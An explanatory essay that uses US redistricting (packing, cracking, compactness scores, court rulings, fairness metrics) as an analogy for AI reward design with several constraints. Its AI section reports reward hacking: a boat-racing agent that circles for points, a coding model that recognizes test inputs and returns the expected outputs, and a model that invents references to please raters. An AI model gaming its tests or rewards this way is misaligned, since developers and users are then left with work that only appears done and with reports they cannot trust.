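# Meeting every metric and missing the purpose: what redistricting shows about AI objectives with several constraints

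## How districts are drawn and how AI objectives are written

Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral district boundaries, which American states normally do once a decade, after the census. Reward design is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that deals with the scores developers use to shape a model's behavior in training. Both aim at an outcome that is hard to state exactly, such as fair representation or an honest and useful assistant. No court or computer can check for the outcome itself, so people write a list of measurable requirements instead, and a mapmaker or a training process looks for the option that scores best. That option can meet every requirement and still defeat their purpose.

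Four terms apply to both redistricting and AI objectives. The *intent* is what the people who wrote the requirements wanted them to achieve, whether or not they wrote it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what they wanted. The *specification* is the full written list of what to maximize and which constraints must hold. An *optimizer* is any person, program or training process that searches for the option that scores best on some goal, such as a political consultant using mapping software or the algorithm that adjusts a neural network.

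### Districts, packing and cracking

The US House of Representatives has 435 members, each representing a separate district. The candidate with the most votes usually wins the seat, and votes for the other candidates elect no one. The number of seats a party wins therefore depends on where its voters live and where the district lines run, as well as on how many voters it has.

A mapmaker can favor either party by *packing* and *cracking* the other party's voters. Packing concentrates them in a few districts that their party wins by far more than it needs, and cracking spreads the rest thinly over districts that it loses. For example, a state might have 500 voters, split evenly between two parties, and five districts of 100 voters each. The mapmaker could pack 90 of the first party's supporters into one district and spread the other 160 evenly over the remaining four, where they would lose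 60 to 40. The second party would then win four of the five seats with half the vote.

Americans call such a map a gerrymander. The word combines "salamander" with the name of Elbridge Gerry, the governor of Massachusetts who in 1812 approved districts that helped his own party. An opposition newspaper compared the shape of one district to a salamander.

Single-member districts often cannot give each party seats in proportion to its votes, which makes proportionality hard to use as the definition of a fair map. The mathematician Moon Duchin (2021), in *Introduction*, uses Massachusetts as an example. Republicans there usually win more than a third of the vote in federal statewide races, yet at the time of writing they had not won a House seat since 1994. The towns that preferred George W. Bush in the 2000 presidential election held under 3% of the state's population, so no grouping of whole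 towns, whatever its shape, could have produced a district that he carried. Because this can happen without gerrymandering, a seat count far out of line with the vote is weak evidence of gerrymandering on its own, which is one reason lawmakers have written rules about things that are easier to measure.

### Equal population, contiguity and compactness

The oldest of these rules dates from 1842, when Congress required House districts to be contiguous. One historian called this "an attempt to forbid the practice of the gerrymander", a phrase the Supreme Court quoted in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). Congress added requirements for equal population in 1872 and compactness in 1901. All three have since dropped out of federal statutes but survive in court rulings and state law.

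*Equal population* means that a state's districts must hold nearly the same number of people. The Supreme Court has required this since the 1960s under the slogan "one person, one vote", reasoning that each representative should answer to about the same number of constituents. Congressional districts within a state now mostly differ by one person or none in the census count, as Duchin notes. This precision does little to constrain mapmakers. When Maryland's Democrats redrew their state in 2011, equal population required them to remove about 10,000 residents from the Sixth District, which a Republican had held for nearly two decades. They moved roughly 360,000 voters out and 350,000 others in. The new district met the population requirement but had about 66,000 fewer registered Republicans, and a Democrat won the seat in 2012.

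*Contiguity* means that each district must be one connected piece. Duchin counts only around 30 states that require it by law. It is mostly easy to check, though people sometimes disagree about islands and water crossings.

*Compactness* is how regular a district's shape is, by a chosen formula. At least 37 states refer to it, almost always without defining it, and in most places officials judge it by eye. James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers* that citizens should live near enough to a central point to assemble there, and a representative of a district of manageable size could know its local interests. Compactness was originally a practical proxy for this closeness. It also seemed to guard against gerrymanders, since a boundary that bends to include one neighborhood and avoid the next suggests that somebody was choosing voters.

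Two formulas are common. The Polsby-Popper score compares a district's area with the length of its boundary:

Polsby-Popper = 4π × area ÷ perimeter²

The factor 4π makes a circle score 1, and every other shape scores less. A square scores about 0.79, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide scores about 0.26. The Reock score is the district's area as a share of the area of the smallest circle that encloses it. A circle again scores 1, a square about 0.64, and the long rectangle about 0.13.

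Polsby-Popper and Reock scores can conflict because a wiggly edge lowers the first and a stretched-out shape lowers the second. If many small indentations double the length of a district's boundary while its area stays the same, its Polsby-Popper score falls to a quarter of its former value and its Reock score hardly changes. This difference matters for real districts such as Alabama's First, one of Duchin's examples. A good part of its ragged outline has nothing to do with politics, because it follows the jagged Gulf coast on one side, two rivers on another, and county lines for much of the rest. When Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ordered a new congressional map in 2018, it asked for five different shape scores for every district but did not explain how it would weigh them.

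### The courts and the maps of 2026

None of these rules mentions political parties, and for decades plaintiffs asked federal judges to strike down partisan maps. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that effort in *Rucho*, by five votes to four. The case covered a North Carolina map drawn by Republicans and the Maryland map drawn by Democrats. Chief Justice John Roberts called both "highly partisan, by any measure", but the majority held that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

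The majority argued largely that the intent is hard to state. Fairness might mean more competitive districts, an appropriate share of safe seats for each party, or adherence to the traditional criteria, and the majority found nothing in the Constitution that would let a judge choose among them. Even after choosing, a judge would have to decide how much partisanship is too much. The majority rejected every proposed test, including a comparison with what the state's own criteria would produce. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that lower courts had already settled on workable standards, which let judges strike down the worst maps without imposing their own theory of fairness.

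State courts can still hear such claims where state law provides a standard to apply. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out a congressional map the year before *Rucho*. Since 2010, Florida's constitution has banned districts drawn to favor a party, but a written ban does not guarantee a quick remedy. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court voted 6–1 to let a new Republican map stand for the coming election while a lawsuit against it continued, according to the Associated Press' *Florida court allows use of new US House districts drawn by Republicans* (2026). The court did not rule on whether the map broke the ban. In *One Decade, One Map*, the law professor Joshua Douglas (2026) proposes that state judges presume a second map in the same decade is unlawful unless the state can give a valid, non-political reason for it. Judges applying this rule would not have to measure a map's partisan bias.

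Nine states voted in newly drawn House districts in November 2026, most of them after President Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw. The new maps in Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee and Texas favored Republicans, and those in California and Utah were expected to help Democrats. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) put the possible net Republican gain at up to nine seats. In April, the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* had also narrowed Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids maps that dilute the votes of racial minorities. Challengers now need evidence for a strong inference that the state intentionally disadvantaged minority voters because of their race, and any alternative map they propose must also achieve the state's partisan goals (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional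 Redistricting*, 2026). Democrats still won at least 257 seats. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, reported that Republicans lost all nine of the seats redrawn in their favor that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic. But Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimated that the party won several more seats than it would have under the 2024 maps. That comparison is a better measure of the new maps' effect. *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026) lists Maryland, Mississippi, New York and Wisconsin as states that may redraw before 2028.

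### Training a model on a reward

Chatbots run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but gives it no particular tendency to be useful.

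Developers then shape the model's behavior, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a rule called the *reward function* gives its answer a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever the reward function scores highly.

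For some tasks a short program can do the scoring. It can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. No short program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like that, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better, and then train a second network on the choices. This is a *reward model*, a trained model that predicts human or expert judgments and supplies the score. In the usual setup it gives each answer a number *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

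P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Developers fit the reward model until these probabilities match the choices people made, and can then use it to score millions of answers that nobody has read.

The resulting number measures the intent imperfectly. It estimates what a rater would choose, and raters have limited time and judge from what they can see. If they cannot check an answer's references, they may well prefer answers with more of them. A reward model fitted to those choices will score references highly, and a language model trained on it will supply references whether or not they are real.

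*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The system learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players but never finished the race. Similarly, a coding model rewarded for the number of tests it passes can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

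The obvious fix is to add more measures. If raters' preferences push a model toward long answers, designers can subtract points for length. If a reward for helpfulness leads a model to help with dangerous requests, they can train a separate reward model on judgments of harm. They also commonly penalize the model for drifting far from its behavior before reinforcement learning, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those the raters saw. Each addition addresses a particular failure, much as Congress added a contiguity requirement in response to gerrymandering.

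### Objectives and constraints

Designers can add a measurement to a specification as part of the objective, the quantity to maximize, or as a constraint, a condition that an option has to meet. The choice can change which option wins. Suppose a model can give three answers. Answer A scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, B scores 6 and 5, and C scores 7 and 4. If the objective is the sum of the two scores, A wins with 12 points against 11 for each of the others, because its higher helpfulness outweighs its lower safety. If the objective is helpfulness alone and safety must be at least 4, A is ineligible and C wins.

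The 4 in this example is a *threshold*, the value of a metric at which an option passes or fails. The constraint prevents the optimizer from lowering safety below the threshold to gain helpfulness. Extra safety above the threshold doesn't improve an option's ranking, which is why C beats the safer B. An optimizer that can gain something by giving up safety will tend to choose options that barely meet the threshold.

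Redistricting law consists almost entirely of constraints, except in a few states that give priority to competitive or responsive districts. Whoever draws the map supplies the objective. North Carolina's Republican leaders told their mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, to preserve a delegation of ten Republicans and three Democrats, and one leader said he had aimed for ten because he did not believe eleven was possible. Maryland's Democrats told Eric Hawkins, the consultant who drew their map, to produce seven reliable Democratic seats out of eight and protect every Democratic incumbent. According to Kagan's dissent, mapmakers can generate thousands of maps by computer and choose the one that gives their party the greatest advantage, usually while still meeting the traditional requirements. In AI training, the developer writes both the objective and the constraints, so the optimizer has no separate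 goal like a mapmaker's partisan one, but it can still go wrong by pursuing exactly what the developer wrote.

Constraints can look strict and still leave a mapmaker many choices. Duchin uses a toy state of 16 squares in a four-by-four grid, to be divided into four districts. Without any rules, there are about 179 million ways to divide it. Requiring four squares in each district cuts that to 2.6 million, and also requiring each district to be connected cuts it to 117. Those 117 plans are the mapmaker's *slack*, the freedom an optimizer has left after meeting every constraint. Pennsylvania, with 9,059 precincts to divide among 18 districts, has so many lawful plans that no computer could list them. Under the size and connectedness rules, how people in each precinct vote is an *unmeasured feature*, meaning that it matters to the intent but no metric depends on it.

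## Why rules on population, contiguity and compactness leave the winner open

### A state of 50 voters

Suppose 50 voters live in a grid of 10 rows and 5 columns, one to a square. The 30 voters in the left three columns support party A, and the 20 in the right two columns support party B. The state needs five districts of ten voters each. *Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (2018) uses a state with the same numbers to try out methods of detecting gerrymanders.

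One map makes each column a district. A wins three seats and B wins two, matching their 60% and 40% shares of the vote. Each district has an area of 10 and a perimeter of 22, so its Polsby-Popper score is 4π × 10 ÷ 22², or 0.26. Another map makes each pair of rows a district. Each district is two squares by five, with a perimeter of 14 and a score of 0.64. It contains six A voters and four B voters, so A wins all five seats.

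If the law requires a score of at least 0.3, the columns are illegal and the row pairs are legal. The threshold excludes the proportional map and admits the sweep. It also admits a map that gives B most of the seats with 40% of the vote. Here each digit is one voter's district:

```
4 1 1 1 1
4 4 1 1 1
4 4 1 1 1
4 4 2 2 2
4 4 2 2 2
4 2 2 2 2
5 3 3 3 3
5 5 3 3 3
5 5 3 3 3
5 5 5 5 5
```

B wins districts 1, 2 and 3, each by six votes to four. The mapmaker has packed A's other 18 voters into districts 4 and 5. District 5 has the lowest score on the map, at 0.39. No map could give B more seats, because winning four would take 24 votes.

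All three maps have connected districts of equal population, and the two lopsided maps are also the more compact. This can happen because population, contiguity and compactness depend only on where people live and where the lines run, not on how anyone votes. Suppose A's supporters filled the top six rows instead, and B's filled the bottom four. Every district on every map would keep its population and its compactness score, but the map of row pairs would split the seats three to two, and the map of columns would give A all five. The same 0.3 threshold would then admit the proportional map and exclude the one that gives A every seat.

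### What mathematicians have proved about compact districts

The sweep does not depend on a tidy grid. Soberón, in *Gerrymandering, Sandwiches, and Topology*, shows that a mapmaker can always give the majority party every seat, using districts of equal size and convex shape. A convex shape has no dents or holes, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. (Soberón makes an exception for dents in the state's own border.)

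The argument starts from the ham sandwich theorem, which states that one straight line can cut two sets of points in half at once. Suppose one line halves A's voters and a parallel line halves B's. Both lines then rotate gradually, staying parallel and shifting so that each still halves its own group. After half a turn they are back where they started but point the other way, so the line that was on the left is now on the right. They must therefore have coincided at some point during the turn, forming a single line that halved both groups. The mapmaker cuts the state along that line and does the same in each half. Two rounds give four districts and three rounds give eight, each with the same mix of voters as the whole state. Later theorems extend the result to any number of districts.

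Soberón's result assumes that the mapmaker knows how everyone will vote, that there are only two parties, that no three voters stand on one straight line, and that the boundary can pass between any two neighbors. Real mapmakers have past results by precinct and have to guess the rest. Convex districts also aren't necessarily compact, since a long sliver is convex but scores badly on Polsby-Popper. The method is politically risky too, because a party with 51% of the vote would hold every district with 51% and could lose them all in a swing of little more than a point.

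A party that isn't sure of a majority can gain too. Alexeev and Mixon (2017), in *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, modeled a circular state with two districts, in which each voter picks a party by the toss of a fair coin. The mapmaker sees the votes and then chooses a line through the center that divides the voters equally. Half-disks are the most compact pair of districts that a circle allows, whether one measures perimeter, convexity or spread. With very many voters, the mapmaker's party wins both seats half the time, one seat about 46% of the time and neither about 4% of the time. It wins on average

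3/4 − 1 ÷ (2(1 + e^π)) ≈ 73%

of the seats. When the party is ahead statewide, rotating the line finds a cut that leaves it ahead in both halves. When it is behind, random clumps of supporters usually let it save one seat.

Alexeev and Mixon also drew maps of Wisconsin, using real returns instead of coin-toss voters and eight districts instead of two. The returns came from the 2016 presidential election, which Donald Trump won there by fewer than 23,000 votes out of about 2.8 million. They divided the state by repeated straight cuts, each splitting a region into two nearly equal populations. One set of cuts produced eight Republican districts, and another produced seven Democratic ones, the most possible for the party that lost statewide. Because the maps were fitted to a past election, they show how much choice straight cuts leave but give little evidence of how long either advantage would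 last.

Adding a fairness score to rules on population and compactness can make the rules impossible to satisfy together. Alexeev and Mixon (2017) proved this in *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* for three requirements. The number of voters in each district must stay within a fixed percentage of the average, and every district's Polsby-Popper compactness score must stay above a fixed minimum. The third requirement limits the efficiency gap, which is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes as a share of all votes cast. Whenever the parties are nearly tied statewide, the gap must stay at least a fixed distance below its maximum of one half. However loosely lawmakers set these numbers, short of dropping a requirement altogether, there is some arrangement of voters for which no map satisfies all three.

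The proof uses a map where the two parties' voters are mixed finely and evenly, with A slightly ahead in every neighborhood. A compact district consists mostly of whole neighborhoods, so if every district is compact, A wins them all and every vote for B is wasted. B can gain a majority in a district only if the boundary cuts through a large share of the neighborhoods to pick out B's supporters, which makes the boundary extremely long.

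One of their examples has five A voters and four B voters in each of 64 blocks. A line-drawing program that ignored votes divided the state into five districts with compactness scores above 0.70. A won all five with 56% of the vote, and the efficiency gap was 38%. The two mathematicians then drew a map by hand that had a gap of about 2%, but its least compact district scored only 0.12.

The 2017 proof needed just one bad arrangement of voters. Alexeev and Mixon (2024), in *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist*, showed that nearly all evenly spread populations are bad in this way. Suppose *n* people live at random points across a state, a minority makes up a fraction α of them (less than half), and a district must hold at least a fraction β of the population. The minority can be a party or a racial group. With a probability that approaches 1 as *n* grows, every district in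 which the minority has a majority satisfies

Polsby-Popper ≤ c × 1/(1 − 2α) × (log n)² ÷ √(βn)

where c is a fixed constant. The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as the population grows, so such a district must have a wildly contorted boundary. The theorem does not give a value for c, which means that nobody can use it to work out the right threshold for a particular state.

Real populations are not evenly mixed. If all of A's voters lived in the west and all of B's in the east, it would be easy to draw districts that are both compact and fair. Alexeev and Mixon leave open where actual states fall between these two extremes. Massachusetts, where Republicans are thinly spread, is close to the evenly mixed end. In a state like that, a strict compactness rule helps whichever party is ahead.

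### Room inside the population limit

Each of the three rules also has a tolerance or a definition that a mapmaker can exploit. Federal courts allow larger population differences between state legislative districts than between congressional ones. If the largest and smallest legislative districts differ by less than 10% of the ideal population, judges presume the plan is lawful.

Georgia's Democrats used almost all of that range in 2001 and 2002. Their software could have produced districts within one person of each other. Their state House and Senate plans instead ran from 4.99% below the ideal population to 4.99% above it, a total of 9.98%. The direction of the deviations followed party lines:

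| Districts | Overfilled | Underfilled |
|---|---|---|
| House, Republican-leaning | 50 | 13 |
| House, Democratic-leaning | 22 | 59 |
| Senate, Republican-leaning | 19 | 7 |
| Senate, Democratic-leaning | 8 | 22 |

An underfilled district elects a legislator with fewer people, so a region of underfilled districts keeps more seats than its population justifies. Rural south Georgia and inner Atlanta had been losing population relative to the Republican-leaning suburbs. Linda Meggers, who did most of the drafting for the House, testified that she "lassoed" the whole south as if it were one big district and worked out how many seats she could draw there within the 5% limit. The plans also put 37 of the 74 Republican House members into districts with another incumbent, compared with nine of the 105 Democrats.

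In *Larios v. Cox* (2004), a three-judge panel of the federal District Court for the Northern District of Georgia struck down both plans on population alone, having dismissed a partisan gerrymandering claim before the trial. The judges held that 10% "is not a safe harbor", because a smaller deviation only shifts the burden of proof to the challengers. They found that no consistent policy, such as compactness, contiguity or following county lines, explained the pattern. By the same reasoning, they upheld Georgia's congressional plan, because avoiding extra precinct splits explained the 72-person difference between its largest and smallest districts. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment that June in *Cox v. Larios* (2004).

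The judges defended the threshold with unusual success. They treated the number as a presumption, without tightening it, and examined how the mapmakers had used the leeway it gave them. This required testimony, expert analysis and a four-day trial. The Democrats had actually gained little. In the 2002 election they went from 105 to 107 House seats and from 32 to 30 Senate seats, and four of their senators then switched parties, which gave Republicans control of the chamber.

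In New York, where Republicans led the state Senate, Prisoners of the Census notes in *Federal court strikes down Georgia legislative districting plan* that the Senate districts in Queens were all oversized, right at the legal maximum. The spokesperson for Dean Skelos, who led the Senate's redistricting task force, told the *New York Times*, "It's legal, what more do you want?"

Mapmakers can use even an exact population requirement as an excuse. Maryland's Third Congressional District was one of the most contorted in the country under the Democrats' 2011 map. The Democrat who chaired the redistricting subcommittee called population "the No. 1 driving characteristic", but Duchin doubts he believed this. Equal population forces mapmakers to split some counties, but they can choose which ones and how often. Cover and Niven, in *Geographic Gerrymandering*, examined congressional maps in 35 states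 and counted only the splits that equal population did not require. About 53% of residents lived in a county with at least one of these splits. Heavily Democratic counties had more of them than heavily Republican ones, even where Democrats drew the lines.

### Districts that touch at a corner

Applying a contiguity rule requires someone to decide what counts as touching. All of Georgia's districts were technically contiguous, as state law required. Six House districts and 17 Senate districts were connected only across water, on the theory that a person could see from one shore to the other. Five House districts and one Senate district had pieces connected only at a single point. A principal architect of the Senate plan testified that he was "never quite sure" what contiguity meant.

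The definition of contiguity greatly affects how many plans a mapmaker can choose from. In Duchin's four-by-four toy state, the number of possible plans rises from 117 to 2,620 if squares that meet only at a corner count as connected.

States cannot simply ban every gap, however. In *Gerrymandering and Compactness*, Barnes and Solomon (2018) found that 84 of the 441 congressional districts in Census data (which include those of territories) had more than one piece, often because of islands. Wisconsin's 61st Assembly District was in pieces because the city of Racine had annexed detached land and the state required districts to consist of whole wards. Any workable rule needs exceptions for such cases, and a mapmaker can look for ways to use those exceptions.

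### Choosing how to measure a shape

A law that simply requires "compact" districts leaves open how to measure compactness. Barnes and Solomon list nine choices behind any compactness score, including the formula, the treatment of islands and state borders, the map projection (the method of flattening the curved Earth) and the resolution of the boundary data. They took ten congressional districts widely regarded as gerrymandered and had a program search for the settings that made each one look least compact, and then most compact, relative to the rest of the country. North Carolina's First, Illinois's Fourth and Pennsylvania's Seventh moved from obvious outliers to about average. North Carolina's Twelfth and Texas's 35th moved much closer to the average but could not reach it.

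Resolution affects Polsby-Popper scores the most. The Census Bureau publishes district boundaries at four levels of detail, and the average district has 8,914 boundary points at the finest level and 70 at the coarsest. A coarse outline usually raises the score because it skips small bends. Kentucky's Third District, bordered by the Ohio River to the north, loses its rough edges this way. Someone who supplied the data could also lower a district's score substantially by adding a ripple to the boundary that is too fine to see.

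Projection raises a more basic difficulty, because compactness formulas are for flat shapes and districts lie on a globe. *The Gerrymandering Jumble* (Bar-Natan, Najt and Schutzman, 2019) proves that, for each of the Polsby-Popper, Reock and convex hull scores, every projection reverses the ranking of some pair of shapes. The convex hull score is a district's area as a share of the area of the smallest convex shape that contains it. The reversal happens with Polsby-Popper because all circles on a flat map score 1, whatever their size, but on a sphere the same formula gives larger circles higher scores, and a flat map cannot preserve that ordering.

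The effect on compactness scores depends on the projection. For districts in the contiguous states, Barnes and Solomon found that switching from a projection fitted to the district to one fitted to the contiguous states as a whole changed scores by less than 0.009 in 99% of cases. Bar-Natan and colleagues tested the plain latitude-longitude grid, which is the default in Census mapping data, so an analyst could use it just by failing to change a setting. Switching to it hardly changed the Polsby-Popper and convex hull rankings, but it shifted some Reock scores by more than 0.1 and left almost no correlation between a state's Reock rankings before and after.

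These examples show what somebody could do. Barnes and Solomon found their extreme scores by deliberately searching for them, and Bar-Natan and colleagues found no court case decided on the basis of a Reock score. A legislature could remove most of this flexibility by specifying the formula, the data and the projection, and by requiring analysts to publish their code, as Barnes and Solomon recommend. They warn that even a well-specified standard may allow unreasonable districts. In the 50-voter state, every score was certain, and both lopsided maps still met the threshold.

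### How much the rules restrain

The rules do exclude many maps. If equal population were the only requirement, geography would not limit packing and cracking, and a party could win a share of seats just under twice its share of the vote, according to *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014). *Political districting without geography* (2021) calculates that a party with 41% of the vote could win eight seats out of ten, and one with 26% could control a legislature. Such maps would need to combine voters from all over the state in exact proportions. *Fair Division and Redistricting* concludes that geometric rules usually prevent a party from reaching this maximum, but that in most cases the party drawing the lines can still win a much larger share of seats than of votes.

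Whether compactness rules make a gerrymander harder depends on what the mapmaker would have done without them. Georgia's drafters ignored compactness, and the average perimeter-based score of a state Senate district fell from 0.27 in the 1996 plan to 0.16. A firm requirement would have forced them to draw different districts, but it might not have changed who won. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Republican legislative leaders proposed a replacement for the map that the state's Supreme Court had thrown out, and their map scored far better on all five of the court's shape formulas. Duchin applied both maps to the votes from the 2016 US Senate race, which the parties had split almost evenly, and found that Democrats had a majority in four of the 18 districts on each. She suspects that many past districts were ugly only because nobody had pressed mapmakers to tidy them.

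Pressure to avoid odd shapes can also make gerrymanders harder to spot. According to *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021), public anger at contorted districts led mapmakers to draw plans that look natural but are one-in-a-billion outliers compared with unbiased ones. In a joint statement quoted in Gibbons's *gerrymandering* (2018), the American Mathematical Society and the American Statistical Association wrote, "Existing requirements for districts generally do not prevent partisan gerrymandering."

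### A tilt that nobody designed

A map can favor one party even when its author has no interest in the result. For each of nine states, Duchin had a computer draw 50,000 compact, contiguous and equally populated plans without using any election data, and then counted the seats each party would have won based on recent votes. The party with fewer votes statewide tended to get less than a proportional share of seats, and Republicans had a separate advantage. In states that lean Republican, the two effects add up. Ohio's Democratic candidate for the US Senate won 39% of the vote in 2016. A proportional share would be about six of the state's 16 congressional districts, but few of the random plans gave him even four.

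Duchin thinks the effect of clustering is more complicated than the usual explanation suggests. That explanation is that Democrats live close together in cities, so even party-blind lines create urban districts that they win by far more than they need. She took a six-by-six grid with six districts, in which a minority party had a third of the voters, and tried four arrangements of those voters. Two seats would be proportional. Averaged over all 451,206 possible plans, the minority won 0.55 seats in the most scattered arrangement and 2.16 in the most favorable one. When she gave compact plans more weight, the first average fell to 0.30 and the second rose slightly to 2.23, so the effect of favoring compact districts depended on where the minority party's voters lived.

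Geography makes some results more likely when a mapmaker ignores votes, but it does not determine the result. Duchin stresses that her Ohio results do not rule out a plan with six Democratic seats, and that a person can sometimes easily draw by hand a kind of map that never appears among the random ones. *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* asks whether it is more equitable to use a plan drawn without partisan considerations that gives a party 25% of the seats for 46% of the vote, or one that comes closer to proportionality. If both plans have equally populated, connected and compact districts, the traditional rules give no reason to prefer either.

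## Adding scores of partisan fairness, and searching for maps that pass them

Lawmakers who want a rule that responds to votes can measure votes directly. Political scientists and mathematicians have proposed scores that reduce a map and a set of election results to a single number, where zero is supposed to mean that the map favors neither party. Mapping software reports these scores automatically, and expert witnesses cite them in court. In 2021 the US House passed a bill that named several of them as ways to show that a map unduly favors a party, as DeFord and Veomett (2024) recount in *Bounds and Bugs*. A mapmaker who knows which score a court or commission will use can search for maps that pass it.

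### Four scores

The *efficiency gap*, which Alexeev and Mixon's impossibility theorem limits, depends on what counts as a wasted vote. A vote for a losing candidate is wasted, and so is every vote for a winner beyond half of the district's total.

Efficiency gap = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) ÷ all votes cast

A positive result means the map favors party A. If A wins a district by six votes to four, A wastes one vote and B wastes four. Exactly half the votes in any district are wasted, so the score lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

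When every district casts the same number of votes, the formula reduces to

Efficiency gap = A's seat share − 2 × A's vote share + 1/2

The margins in individual districts no longer appear in the formula. *Political districting without geography* proves a version for unequal districts, in which the share of voters living in districts that A wins replaces A's seat share. The gap is zero when a party with 60% of the vote wins 70% of the seats, and it stays at zero only if each additional point of the vote brings two more points of seats. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) describes this as a winner's bonus. The same rule disadvantages small parties, since a zero gap requires that a party with 30% of the vote get 10% of the seats and a party with 25% get none.

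The *mean-median difference* looks for lopsided districts instead.

Mean-median difference = A's median district vote share − A's mean district vote share

If a mapmaker packs B's voters into a few districts, A does very badly there, which lowers A's mean but not its median. The difference is then positive, which again indicates an advantage for A. People often read it as how far A's vote share can fall below half while A still wins half the seats. For example, with a median of 50% and a mean of 40%, A would win half the seats with 40% of the vote. This reading assumes *uniform swing*, in which every district moves by the same number of points when opinion shifts.

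The *declination* is the difference between the angles of two lines, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Both lines are drawn on a plot of B's vote share in each district, ordered from B's weakest to its strongest. The first runs from the average of the districts B lost to the point on the 50% mark where its wins begin, and the second runs from there to the average of the districts B won. If the mapmaker has packed and cracked B's voters, B loses narrowly and wins by huge margins, so the first line is nearly flat and the second is steep. The declination is undefined if one party wins every seat.

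The *GEO metric*, short for Geography and Election Outcome, also accounts for which districts are neighbors. For each party, it counts the additional districts the party could make competitive, without losing any it already holds, if neighboring districts swapped plausible numbers of votes. A high count suggests that different lines would help that party.

The first two scores are easy to work out for the three maps of the 50-voter state, where A has 60% of the vote.

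| Map | Seats for A | Seats for B | Efficiency gap | Mean-median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns (proportional) | 3 | 2 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Pairs of rows (A's sweep) | 5 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| B's gerrymander | 2 | 3 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The efficiency gap clearly identifies the two lopsided maps. But if the law set a limit of 8%, the proportional map would fail too, and so would every other map of this state. The gap would be zero only if A won three and a half of the five seats. Three seats give a gap of −10% and four give +10%, so no whole number of seats is within the limit. The problem shrinks as the number of districts grows. With ten, A could win seven and the gap would be zero.

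The mean-median difference does much worse. Of the three maps, an 8% limit would admit only the sweep, which has a perfect score because A's share is 60% in every district. The proportional map scores +0.40, which wrongly indicates a huge advantage for A. Taken literally, +0.40 means that A could fall to 10% of the vote and still carry its three districts, but uniform swing would then give A a negative vote share in the other two.

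### A search for maps that pass

Fifty voters on a grid are an extreme case. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, tested all four scores on real states by giving an optimizer one goal, as many seats as possible for a chosen party, and one score to keep within limits. They used a technique called the short-burst method:

1. Start from a map that meets the population and contiguity rules and has an acceptable score.
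2. Take ten random steps. Each step merges two neighboring districts and splits them again along a new line, and the resulting map must still meet the rules and the limit on the score.
3. Among the ten new maps, find the one where the chosen party wins the most districts. If there is a tie, take the latest.
4. Begin the next burst of ten steps from that map.

A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a map that no single change would improve. Short bursts let the program pass through slightly worse maps on the way to a better one. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, or 500 bursts, and Ratliff and her colleagues nearly always made ten runs for each combination of map, party and score. They also made runs with no limit on any score, for comparison.

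The study covered Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas. Each state has three maps, for Congress and for the two chambers of its legislature, which makes 18 in all. The limit for the efficiency gap was 8% in either direction, a figure that Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee had suggested when they introduced the measure. The mean-median difference has the same range of possible values and got the same limit. The declination has twice the range, so its limit was 16%. So was the limit for the GEO metric, which the study turned into a single number by taking the difference between the parties' counts and dividing by the number of districts. (The metric's creators advise against using this ratio as a score.)

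These are the largest numbers of seats that the search found for some of the maps:

| Map and party | Total seats | No limit | Declination | Efficiency gap | GEO ratio | Mean-median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Congress, Republicans | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Michigan Congress, Democrats | 13 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Texas Congress, Republicans | 36 | 34 | 31 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| Texas Congress, Democrats | 36 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
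| Texas House, Republicans | 150 | 124 | 109 | 123 | 113 | 124 |
| Pennsylvania House, Republicans | 203 | 145 | 120 | 123 | 130 | 145 |
| Pennsylvania House, Democrats | 203 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

In Michigan, a limit on either the efficiency gap or the declination lowered the Republicans' maximum from 12 seats to eight. A limit on the mean-median difference did not lower it at all. The only map where that limit lowered either party's maximum was Pennsylvania's congressional map, where the Democrats' maximum fell from 11 seats to ten.

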